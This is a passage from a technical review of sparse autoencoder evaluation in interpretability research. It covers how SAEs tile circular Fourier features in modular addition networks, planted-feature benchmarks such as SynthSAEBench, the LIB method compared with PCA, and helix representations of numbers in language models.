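The network is the same in every row and uses only one frequency, but the IPR of the 60-degree latent corresponds to between four and five. The rest of the latent's variance is at multiples of the base frequency. In a network with p = 53 and k = 10, these multiples are 20, 30, 40 and 50, which are equivalent to frequencies 20, 23, 13 and 3. A list compiled from such latents would include these four frequencies, which the network doesn't use. Tiles on a torus score even worse, because a latent that depends equally on two circles can have only about half of its variance at either frequency, even when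 the arcs are wide.

The extra frequencies come from the threshold. Before the threshold, the 60-degree latent's input is cos θ − cos 30°, a pure wave plus a constant, which would score 100%. Many of the neuron scores described earlier use input weights, which also come before the threshold. Comparing those scores with scores for SAE latents' activations would therefore mix two stages of processing as well as two kinds of unit.

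Narrower arcs also make the code sparser on each input, because each latent fires less often, but they make each latent look less specialised by frequency.

Whether a tile is the wrong feature depends partly on which account of the algorithm one accepts. With p = 53 and k = 10, a latent that covers 60 degrees and is centred on zero fires for the sums 0, 5, 11, 16, 21, 32, 37, 42 and 48. These sums are neighbours on the circle, where adjacent sums differ by 16 modulo 53, so the latent detects what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. On their account, it corresponds to something the network computes. The SAE would still misstate the number of features, because each frequency has many such cosets.

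### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can hold a continuous feature.

| Outcome | Latents devoted to the feature | Which of them are active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | No more than the feature's dimensions | The same ones everywhere |
| Shattering | Many | Very few, and different ones in each region |
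| Dilution | Many | Several at once, overlapping with those in nearby regions |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Arcs that hardly overlap would shatter a circle, while broad arcs that overlap heavily would dilute it.

They first tested these categories on planted features, which were eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, in six versions each. Every artificial activation was the sum of points on four of the 48 shapes, placed in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, at L0 values from 3 to 25. For each shape, they chose the few latents whose directions fitted it best, switched off the others and measured how much of the shape's variance remained.

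As L0 rose, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. The best L0 is less clear. Reconstruction from a few latents was best near an L0 of 4, but the grouping method described below separated the shapes most cleanly at an L0 between 8 and 16. The higher range makes more sense geometrically, since four randomly chosen shapes together occupy about ten dimensions.

The definition of capture is also strict for circles. A circle spans two dimensions, but two non-negative latents reach only the wedge between their directions, so they can't cover a circle centred on zero. The four-latent wave solution would therefore fail the definition, although it is the best result one could reasonably expect.

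Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentences in which one quantity varied, such as temperature, age, year or day of the week. They added latents one at a time and measured how well these reproduced the shape that the quantity traced out. The fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions of the shape, which they interpret as dilution. Individual latents responded to limited ranges of the quantity, and neighbouring ranges overlapped.

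This evidence is weaker than the planted test because nobody knows the true features. When the inputs were years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. If the model treats a year as a single quantity, these latents are fragments of that quantity. But if the model handles the digit and the decade separately, the latents may be the correct features, and the smooth curve may be a by-product of combining them. The activations look the same in both cases, so only further experiments on how the model uses them could show which is right.

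Michaud and colleagues had looked for tiling differently, by checking published SAEs for latents with almost identical directions. In some SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined one of these SAEs and found that each of these neighbours was dead, meaning that it never fired. This is evidence against very fine tiling, but not against coarser tiling. The check would miss even a circle tiled by 24 latents, because neighbouring directions would be 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966.

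### Regrouping the latents

If an SAE scatters a feature over many latents, a researcher could try to reassemble it. Similar directions are a poor guide, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues use patterns of activity instead. They record each latent i as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

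p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. After allowing for all the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture should produce positive values of Jᵢⱼ, shattering should produce negative values, and dilution should produce a mixture. An algorithm then groups latents for which Jᵢⱼ is strongly positive or strongly negative.

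On the planted data, the groups matched the 48 shapes well enough to redraw them. The evidence from Llama is more limited, because the comparison between the Ising links and four other measures of similarity used only three latents for each of three concepts. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the concepts best. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

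For modular addition, the method would fail to group all four latents of the wave solution together. It would put the cosine latents in one group and the sine latents in another. The positive cosine latent is on for half the circle, and so is the positive sine latent. They are on together for a quarter of it, exactly as chance would predict, so there is no link between them. The only links are between the positive and negative halves of the same wave, which exclude each other. If the feature were often absent, all four latents would be off together much of the time, and this would link them, but a key frequency is never absent.

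Mackey and colleagues used geometry to separate latents in the modulo-53 network. When an ordinary feature becomes stronger, the activation moves outward along the feature's direction. When an activation moves around a circle centred on zero, it moves at right angles to the radius. A score based on this difference tracked how much of each latent belonged to addition, with an R² of 0.9988. The score separates addition from the network's other job without using the frequencies, but it doesn't separate frequency 10 from frequency 19. It also relies on the circles being nearly perfect, and Mackey and colleagues caution that more complex shapes may be harder to separate.

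Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs against critics who reject them because of tiling. They argue that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so the only problem is that the geometry is badly organised. When they compared different SAEs, individual directions agreed poorly, but the coordinates that the latents gave to points on a particular shape agreed well. They suggest this helps explain why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, since there are many equally good ways to tile the same shape.

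The first part of the reply is right about what an accurate SAE contains. The 22 latents in the modulo-53 test cover the space of the two circles, and someone who knew which latents to combine could apply a Fourier transform and find frequencies 10 and 19. But L0, density and specialisation scores count latents one at a time, so preserving the geometry doesn't correct them. The suggestion about seeds works better for three-dimensional features than for circles. If two SAEs each space four latents evenly around a circle, and one set is rotated 45 degrees from the other, the nearest directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.707, just above the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. In three dimensions the similarity can fall to 0.58, so different tilings could explain mismatches between those features.

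Fel and colleagues go further and call tiling an artifact of the method. They replaced single latents with blocks of several directions and limited how many blocks could be active, but not how many directions an active block could use. On planted shapes, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts only one block or one latent per shape and so gives the block method more directions. Dalili and Mahdavi made a more even comparison on GPT-2. They allowed each method six directions to identify which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday. A single group of directions reached 86.2% accuracy, while up to six separate latents reached at most 68.9%. The groups reconstructed the activations slightly less well.

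The SAE is not always the only source of narrow latents, however. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Fel and colleagues use as an example, SAE latents split the possible orientations of a curve into narrow ranges, while a single block covered them all. But the classifier's own neurons also respond to narrow ranges of orientation, so the SAE partly reproduced a division already in the network. In a modular addition network, the neurons receive whole waves as input, and the narrow arcs come from the SAE.

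## Do the scores used on language models track the true features when those are planted?

A modular addition network has only a few known features, and all of them are circles. Researchers who want to test SAEs against thousands of known features have to plant them in artificial activations. The SAE trains only on these activations, but the researchers still have the list of true directions, so they can compute feature recovery and check whether the scores people use on language models rise with it.

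### From near-complete recovery to 9%

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge ran an early test of this kind in 2022. They planted twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more common than others and let some occur together. They scored recovery by taking each true direction's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction and averaging these maxima. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost completely when the penalty weight was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten, even with a dictionary up to eight times longer than the list of true features. They warned that an SAE with too small a penalty could reconstruct the data well but recover the features poorly.

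Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task much harder. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. An average of 20 features were active on each input. In one version, every feature had a 0.625% chance of being active. In the other, the chances ranged from about 6% to about 3 in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real SAEs. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the number of planted features and the average number active.

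When the features fired at equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When the rates were uneven, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

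A sparsity score would not have revealed these failures, because three of the four designs had the right sparsity even though they learned the wrong features. The researchers had chosen the L0 and density values and meant the SAEs to match the planted data on both.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because a fixed limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's rule doesn't match the data more closely than the other methods' rules do. When features were active at equal rates, the true number of active features typically differed from 20 by four or five. BatchTopK can follow that variation, while TopK always uses exactly 20.

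The recovery percentages for the uneven version also need some interpretation, because they give a feature that is active on 6% of inputs the same weight as one that is active on 3 in a million. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Suppose they recovered exactly the most frequent fraction f. The firing rates span 4.3 powers of ten, so these features would account for about

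1 − 10^(−4.3f)

of all feature activity. That is 50% to 59% for the three weaker designs and about 99% for TopK. On an average input, the weaker SAEs would have a good latent for 10 to 12 of the 20 active features, and TopK would have one for nearly all of them. Like sparsity, recovery looks very different over the whole list and on each input.

### Reconstruction without recovery

A dictionary could explain 71% of the variance without containing any of the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for 0.35², or 12%, of its squared length. Subtracting that part and repeating the search on the remainder, 20 times in all, would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length. Random directions could therefore explain around 90% of the variance, given a good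 enough search. An ordinary SAE computes its latents in a single step and can't search like this, which is one reason it explains less.

### Random parts in SAEs for a real language model

Nobody can compute recovery for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a null test instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each SAE at or near random values, and checked how far the usual scores fell. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate them. With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs each latent responds to stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

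They used three scores besides explained variance:

- For interpretability, one language model describes a latent from its strongest examples. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing gives 0.5.
- For probing, the score is the accuracy of k-sparse probing with k = 1, so the probe reads only the best single latent. Guessing again gives 0.5.
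- For editing, the researcher replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still treat its people as French speakers. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

The baselines came close to the fully trained SAE on all three scores, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Each baseline figure is from the baseline that did best on that score, and no single baseline did well on all of them. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

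| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing doesn't use the decoder, so the frozen decoder's probing score is less surprising than it looks. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a published Gemma SAE so that every latent had the wrong one. Probing accuracy went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two scores, and it did worse. It was 14 points above guessing on probing, compared with 22 for the trained SAE, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

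Training the encoder therefore improves the scores, but random activation patterns still beat guessing by over 60% of the trained SAE's margin. The SAE had 73,728 latents, and with so many, some will separate the examples by luck. The score of the best latent for a concept therefore partly reflects the size of the dictionary.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees. If it turns straight towards a feature that was perpendicular to its start, its cosine similarity with that feature reaches 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal about a feature while staying near its start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature having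 a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

They also tried tighter limits. At 0.95, the probing score fell to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, which are still respectable. Even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with a feature, about 15 times the typical random overlap. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test of whether directions matter, and its editing score was only 0.55.

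That 0.55 may be close to the lowest score that a harmless edit can get. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, the average of failing to change the chosen fact and preserving all the others. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The near-tie on that layer is weak evidence about whether either SAE found real features.

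"Match" also overstates the baselines' overall results. Across all layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* inferred that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised paper criticises the scores and explicitly does not judge SAEs themselves. The evidence supports the revised version. If a partly random SAE can score 0.69 on probing, then a score of 0.69 doesn't prove that an SAE has found the model's features, though the trained SAE may still have found them.

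In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had earlier randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and found similarly interpretable latents in random and trained models, across model sizes and layers. Gerasimov and colleagues also used this control on GPT-2.

Other tests do separate trained directions from random ones. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which applies SAEs to predictions about clinical trials, picked the single best latent for each of many attributes on half of the trials and scored it on the other half. The trained SAE's F1 was 0.18 higher than that of random directions, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.22. But probes built on the two sets of directions predicted whether a trial would be completed about equally well. The trained SAE led by 1.8 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.9. A probe can make up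 for poor directions by combining many of them, which a single latent can't do.

### Planting features with more structure

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to include more of the structure that researchers suspect in language models. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, just as every golden retriever is a dog, and no two children of the same parent can be active together. Some features in different trees also tend to occur together, and some features are far more frequent than others.

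The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this always to be true of SAEs for language models. Even an SAE with a perfect latent for each of the 4,096 most frequent features would miss the others, so its L0 would be below the true average of 34 and the data would look sparser on each input than they are.

The benchmark has two main measures of quality. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature in the way that makes the total similarity as high as possible, and then averages:

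MCC = (1/n) Σ |w · d|,

where w and d are the directions of a matched latent and feature, both of length 1, and n is the number of pairs. Random directions would score up to about 0.15, because each has some 16,000 features to resemble by chance. The other measure is F1, which compares the inputs on which a latent is active with those on which its best-matching feature is active. F1 is close to specialisation as defined here, since it is high only if a latent serves one feature and responds whenever that feature is present.

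The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes finding a feature's direction from identifying when the feature is active. A latent can have the right direction and be active at the wrong times. The survey adds that the percentage of features recovered depends on the rule for matching latents to features. In the tests by Conjecture and by Korznikov and colleagues, one latent could count as the best match for several features, which the one-to-one pairing in MCC prevents.

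The best F1 from any SAE was about 0.88, reached by a Matryoshka SAE. Probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained the information. An unsupervised method may never match the probes, because it has no labels. But all the features here lay along directions, so the gap can't be due to features that don't.

Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the true features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the data relatively badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed it best but had poor MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, and this kind of search can reconstruct data well even with random directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained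 more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The other designs explained less of the variance.

Testing on planted features doesn't settle which design is best, however. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got quite different results. TopK recovered features best, with an average similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20 and 0.83 at an L0 of 100. Matryoshka came last, with 0.31 and 0.38. The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that many Matryoshka latents almost never fired at low L0, and they modified the training to reduce this. Differences in scores between designs therefore partly reflect how the designs were trained.

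TopK came first again on data with more structure, which complicates Korznikov and colleagues' claim that its success on their simpler data was an artefact of the set-up. They base that claim on Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained version. But the scores on Gemma don't measure feature recovery, so they can't show that TopK failed to recover features there.

### Which benchmark scores follow true quality

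Chanin used SynthSAEBench to audit the scores in SAEBench, the collection of tests by Karvonen and colleagues that researchers commonly use to compare SAEs for language models. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the planted data, in five designs at seven L0 values, and adapted three SAEBench tests to work with planted features.

One was probing. Another, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks that probes for related classes still work. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe biased by training on data in which two concepts, such as profession and gender, always go together. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much the bias falls.

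The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true quality. A value of 1 means the score ranks the SAEs in the correct order, and −1 means it ranks them in reverse.

| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one planted feature | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Probing for one planted feature | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for a combination of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
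| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores track MCC reasonably well but F1 much less closely. Chanin attributes this to the probe setting its own threshold for each latent. If a latent responds weakly to many inputs that lack the feature, the threshold can exclude those responses, while F1 counts each one as an error. A good probing score is therefore limited evidence that latents are specialised, meaning active only when their features are present.

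Probing also stops distinguishing between SAEs well before they are perfect. With 16 latents, probing accuracy for single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting of 10 latents, but Chanin also tested it on a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features, with exactly the right activations. This dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. On Gemma, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training at that setting.

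The correlations also changed with the planted data. When Chanin varied how often features were active and how much their strength differed between inputs, SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each new version of the data had only five trained SAEs, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the range suggests that a score that works on one set of planted features may not work on another.

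Some of the scores are also noisy. Chanin repeated the tests on one published Gemma SAE with different random seeds. For one-latent probing with the usual five datasets, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. With 113 datasets, a difference of 0.004 was enough. The probing gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.03, so a single run of the five-dataset test could easily miss it.

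This part of the audit could not test the interpretability and editing scores, because planted directions have no verbal meaning for a language model to describe and no facts for a researcher to edit. This leaves a gap for specialisation in particular, which is usually measured in language models by how well a latent fits a verbal description. The audit could test that score's noise and its response to random SAEs, but not whether it rises when latents match true features.

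### How much favourable data can prove

Every planted feature is a single direction and is inactive on most inputs, but it is disputed whether a language model's features have these properties. If many of them are curved, or active most of the time, results on planted data may not apply to the model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that the assumptions favour SAEs, which makes SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. A method that fails under the conditions it was designed for is unlikely to work under worse ones. SAEs still mix up features on SynthSAEBench, where the features are directions. These failures therefore can't be explained by features not being directions, which is a common excuse for SAE failures on language models.

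This answers the excuse well, but as a general argument it works only if the planted data are easier than a language model in every respect, and in some respects they may be harder. A typical feature in SynthSAEBench has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have that much overlap if it represented a billion features. The overlap shrinks as dimensions are added, and at 6,000 dimensions even ten trillion features would have nearest-neighbour similarities below 0.1. The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the 100-dimensional data that Korznikov and colleagues used, so an SAE that fails on those data might still do well on a large model.

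The same caution applies to Plascencia's small, deliberately difficult data. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, and the typical best match had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7, below the required 0.95. Results like these are convincing evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery, since one counterexample is enough, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of a language model's features an SAE finds.

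Success on planted features would be even harder to transfer to language models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a planted test establishes recovery only for the procedure chosen to generate the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so nobody can set that procedure to match. Real networks may also contain structure that no one has thought to plant.

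SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns from language models, which is a reason to expect its results to transfer to some extent. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka SAEs probe well despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse. This agreement is encouraging, but the language model evidence comes largely from SAEBench scores, and the planted data are supposed to test, in part, whether those scores are reliable.

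These benchmarks leave out features like those in modular addition networks. Each key frequency in such a network is active on every input and needs two directions, whereas no feature in SynthSAEBench is active on more than about 40% of inputs and each lies along one direction. An SAE design could therefore get a perfect score on SynthSAEBench and still split the circle for a key frequency among several latents, each covering part of it.

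## What happens when both kinds of network are scored with the same tool?

Researchers have tried using the same tool on small algorithmic networks and language models in two ways. One group ran a single feature-finding method on modular addition networks and on a language model. Others looked inside language models for the Fourier waves known from modular addition.

### One method for two networks

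Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, proposed a method (LIB for short) that describes each layer's activations along a new set of directions. LIB starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. It drops the directions with almost no variance and rescales the others so that they all vary equally. It then takes account of the next layer. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives that gives, for input x, how much each feature in the next layer would change if the activation moved slightly along each current direction. LIB averages these tables over the data,

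M = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x),

and uses the eigenvectors of M as its final directions. The eigenvalues show how much each direction affects the next layer, so LIB can discard directions that vary a lot but have no effect. It works backwards from the last layer, because each layer's directions depend on those chosen for the next.

Unlike an SAE, LIB never has more directions than the layer has dimensions and doesn't require most of them to be inactive on each input.

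To measure sparsity, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much each direction contributes to each direction in the next layer, averaged this over the inputs, and called the result an edge. They then removed edges, weakest first, until performance fell below a threshold. The number of edges left describes the whole network, not a single input. It also counts connections between features, so it isn't a count of features in either sense used so far.

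### Scores for modular addition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 113, with different random seeds and essentially the same design as Nanda's. Their specialisation score was the share of a direction's variance explained by one Fourier term, such as cos(w(a + b)). The table shows how many of the 30 most important directions, ten from each of three layers, scored above 90%.

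| Method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB leads PCA by 74 to 68 in total, but without seed 4, PCA leads by 63 to 61. Bushnaq and colleagues found no consistent advantage in specialisation, although they describe LIB's representations of the small networks as more interpretable than PCA's in their conclusion. There is better evidence that LIB picks out relevant directions. In the layer between attention and the neurons, they counted 14 PCA directions across the five networks that seemed to have no effect on later layers, but only three such LIB directions.

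About half of the directions scored below 90%, even though these networks compute with waves. One possible reason is that neither method is designed to find single waves. If two frequencies contribute equal variance, PCA can return mixtures of their waves as easily as the separate waves, and a direction halfway between two waves would score 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that directions in later layers don't need to represent single frequencies.

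The score also depends on notation. The product cos(wa) cos(wb) equals half the sum of cos(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a − b)), so it can count as one term or as two terms with 50% of the variance each. Bushnaq and colleagues used whichever form gave the shorter description.

Sparsity was measured as the number of edges needed to keep accuracy above 99.9%. With LIB, the network with seed 0 needed 133 edges across attention and 82 across the neurons. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across attention in all five networks, but in only three across the neurons.

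### Scores for GPT-2 small

Nobody has a list of the features in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore judged specialisation by looking at text that produced high, low and intermediate activations.

The researchers could interpret the first four LIB directions, which tracked a word's position in the text. Position explained about 97% of the variance in them. Most of the other directions they looked at had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, such as "Nugent" and "Tupperware", but also to text that didn't fit this description. Another responded to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain its intermediate activations. PCA directions looked about equally hard to interpret.

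The sparsity test removed edges until the model's loss had risen by 0.1. It could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in both the LIB and PCA bases. LIB did slightly better than PCA in some layers, but the results were noisy.

| | Modular addition | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Test of specialisation | Variance explained by one Fourier term | Inspection of example texts |
| Result with LIB | 13 to 18 of 30 directions above 90% | Four clear directions, few others |
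| Limit on removing edges | Accuracy must stay above 99.9% | Loss may rise by 0.1 |
| Result with LIB | 133 and 82 edges left in one network | 80% to 95% of edges removed |

The specialisation results can't be compared, because the judgements about GPT-2 include nothing equivalent to a count of directions above 90%. The four positional directions come closest, since position is a known property of the input. But the 97% figure counts any function of position, whereas the modular addition score counts only one wave.

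The small network's sparsity result is a count of the edges kept, while GPT-2's is a percentage of edges removed. To convert the count to a percentage, we need the number of possible edges. If all 128 directions in each layer of the small network counted, there would be 16,384 possible edges, and keeping 133 would mean removing 99.2%. If only 40 directions in each layer had enough variance to count, there would be 1,600 possible edges, and the percentage removed would be 91.7%, which is within GPT-2's range. The percentage therefore depends on how many nearly unused directions are counted, as do the density and Gini scores discussed earlier.

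The limits on damage also differ, because GPT-2 is held to a limit on loss and the modular addition network to a limit on accuracy. A loss increase of 0.1 lowers the typical probability GPT-2 gives the correct next word by about 10%. A modular addition network can get every answer right with a loss just under 4.7, if the correct logit barely leads the other 112. The accuracy limit could therefore allow far more damage, and the small network might need more than 133 edges under GPT-2's limit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the 0.1 limit arbitrary and use it only to compare LIB with PCA on the same model, which is a fair use.

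### The model, the method or the criterion?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB did poorly on GPT-2 because language models have more features than dimensions. If so, 768 directions would be too few for each feature to have its own, and the result would come from using a method that doesn't suit the model. SAE features also seemed more interpretable to them than LIB features. This suggests that GPT-2 contains structure that LIB missed, but impressions of interpretability are weak evidence, as the tests with partly random SAEs showed.

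The amount of data may also have mattered. The second step of LIB used only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens) for GPT-2. It used about 10 million tokens for TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model trained on children's stories, and there LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in all the attention and neuron layers. Bushnaq and colleagues can't tell whether the smaller model or the larger sample made the difference. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they would not have considered even an improvement from 80% to 90% good enough.

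Part of the contrast may come from the criterion, because inspection could easily miss a Fourier feature too. One of the five small networks relied heavily on frequency 49. A direction that followed cos(2π × 49(a + b)/113) would respond most strongly when a + b, modulo 113, was 0, 30, 83, 60 or 53. Someone who saw these examples and didn't think of waves might well call the direction meaningless. Researchers could separate the effect of the criterion from that of the model by having people inspect the modular addition directions without the list of frequencies.

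Even labels are an incomplete standard. Bushnaq and colleagues also applied LIB to a small image classifier, where one direction seemed to separate animals from vehicles. The correct label explained only 54% of its variance. But when they replaced each activation with the average for the correct label, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Much of the unexplained variance was therefore probably the network's error rather than a second feature, and a score based on explained variance alone would not distinguish the two.

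### A small network with a Fourier part

The network in *Assign and Add* lies between a pure modular addition network and a language model. It reads a sequence such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19, and must look up the value of b before adding 19 to it modulo 59. The sequences draw on 12 possible variables, and the network has two attention layers followed by one layer of 512 neurons.

The attention layers look up the value of each variable. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it, and the final position receives the names or numbers to be added. The second layer uses those names to retrieve the matching numbers. When b is 17, the neurons therefore receive almost the same activation for b + 19 as for 17 + 19.

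This makes it possible to study the addition separately. The researchers passed each of the 3,481 pairs of numbers directly through the second attention layer's output weights, the neurons and the output layer. This part of the network got all but two pairs right (99.94%). There are far too many combinations of variables, numbers and padding to test every full sequence, but the addition part has few enough inputs to test them all, and it has 29 possible frequencies.

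The lookup part has no such list. Its features are presumably variable names and positions, and the researchers tested it by checking whether each variable name matched itself better than it matched any other. A Fourier score would therefore describe only part of the network, and scoring the whole network would require deciding how to count a variable name against a frequency.

*Assign and Add* shows that a network can keep an addition mechanism separate when it also performs another task, but does not show how sparse that mechanism is. It compares a neuron's input with the predicted wave for only one of the 512 neurons, analyses one training run, and does not report the number of key frequencies.

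### Numbers on a helix

Language models also represent numbers partly as waves. *Close enough?* (2026), which studies multiplication errors, summarises work from 2024 that found low-frequency waves for the rough size of an answer and high-frequency waves for its modular properties. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined both kinds of wave in one formula. They studied three models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

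They approximated the activation for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C B(a),

where C is a table of fitted weights and B(a) contains a itself and the waves cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A single period plus the linear term traces a helix, because the number moves round a circle while it advances along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four periods a generalised helix. It has nine terms, although the sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number.

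To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a problem such as 12 + 30 and replaced its activation for 12 with the fitted activation for another number, say 45. If the fit contains the information the model uses to add, the logit for 75 should rise. The table shows the average rise at the best layer. The two comparison fits, one using the first nine principal components and the other a polynomial in *a*, also had nine terms.

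| Task | Actual activation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

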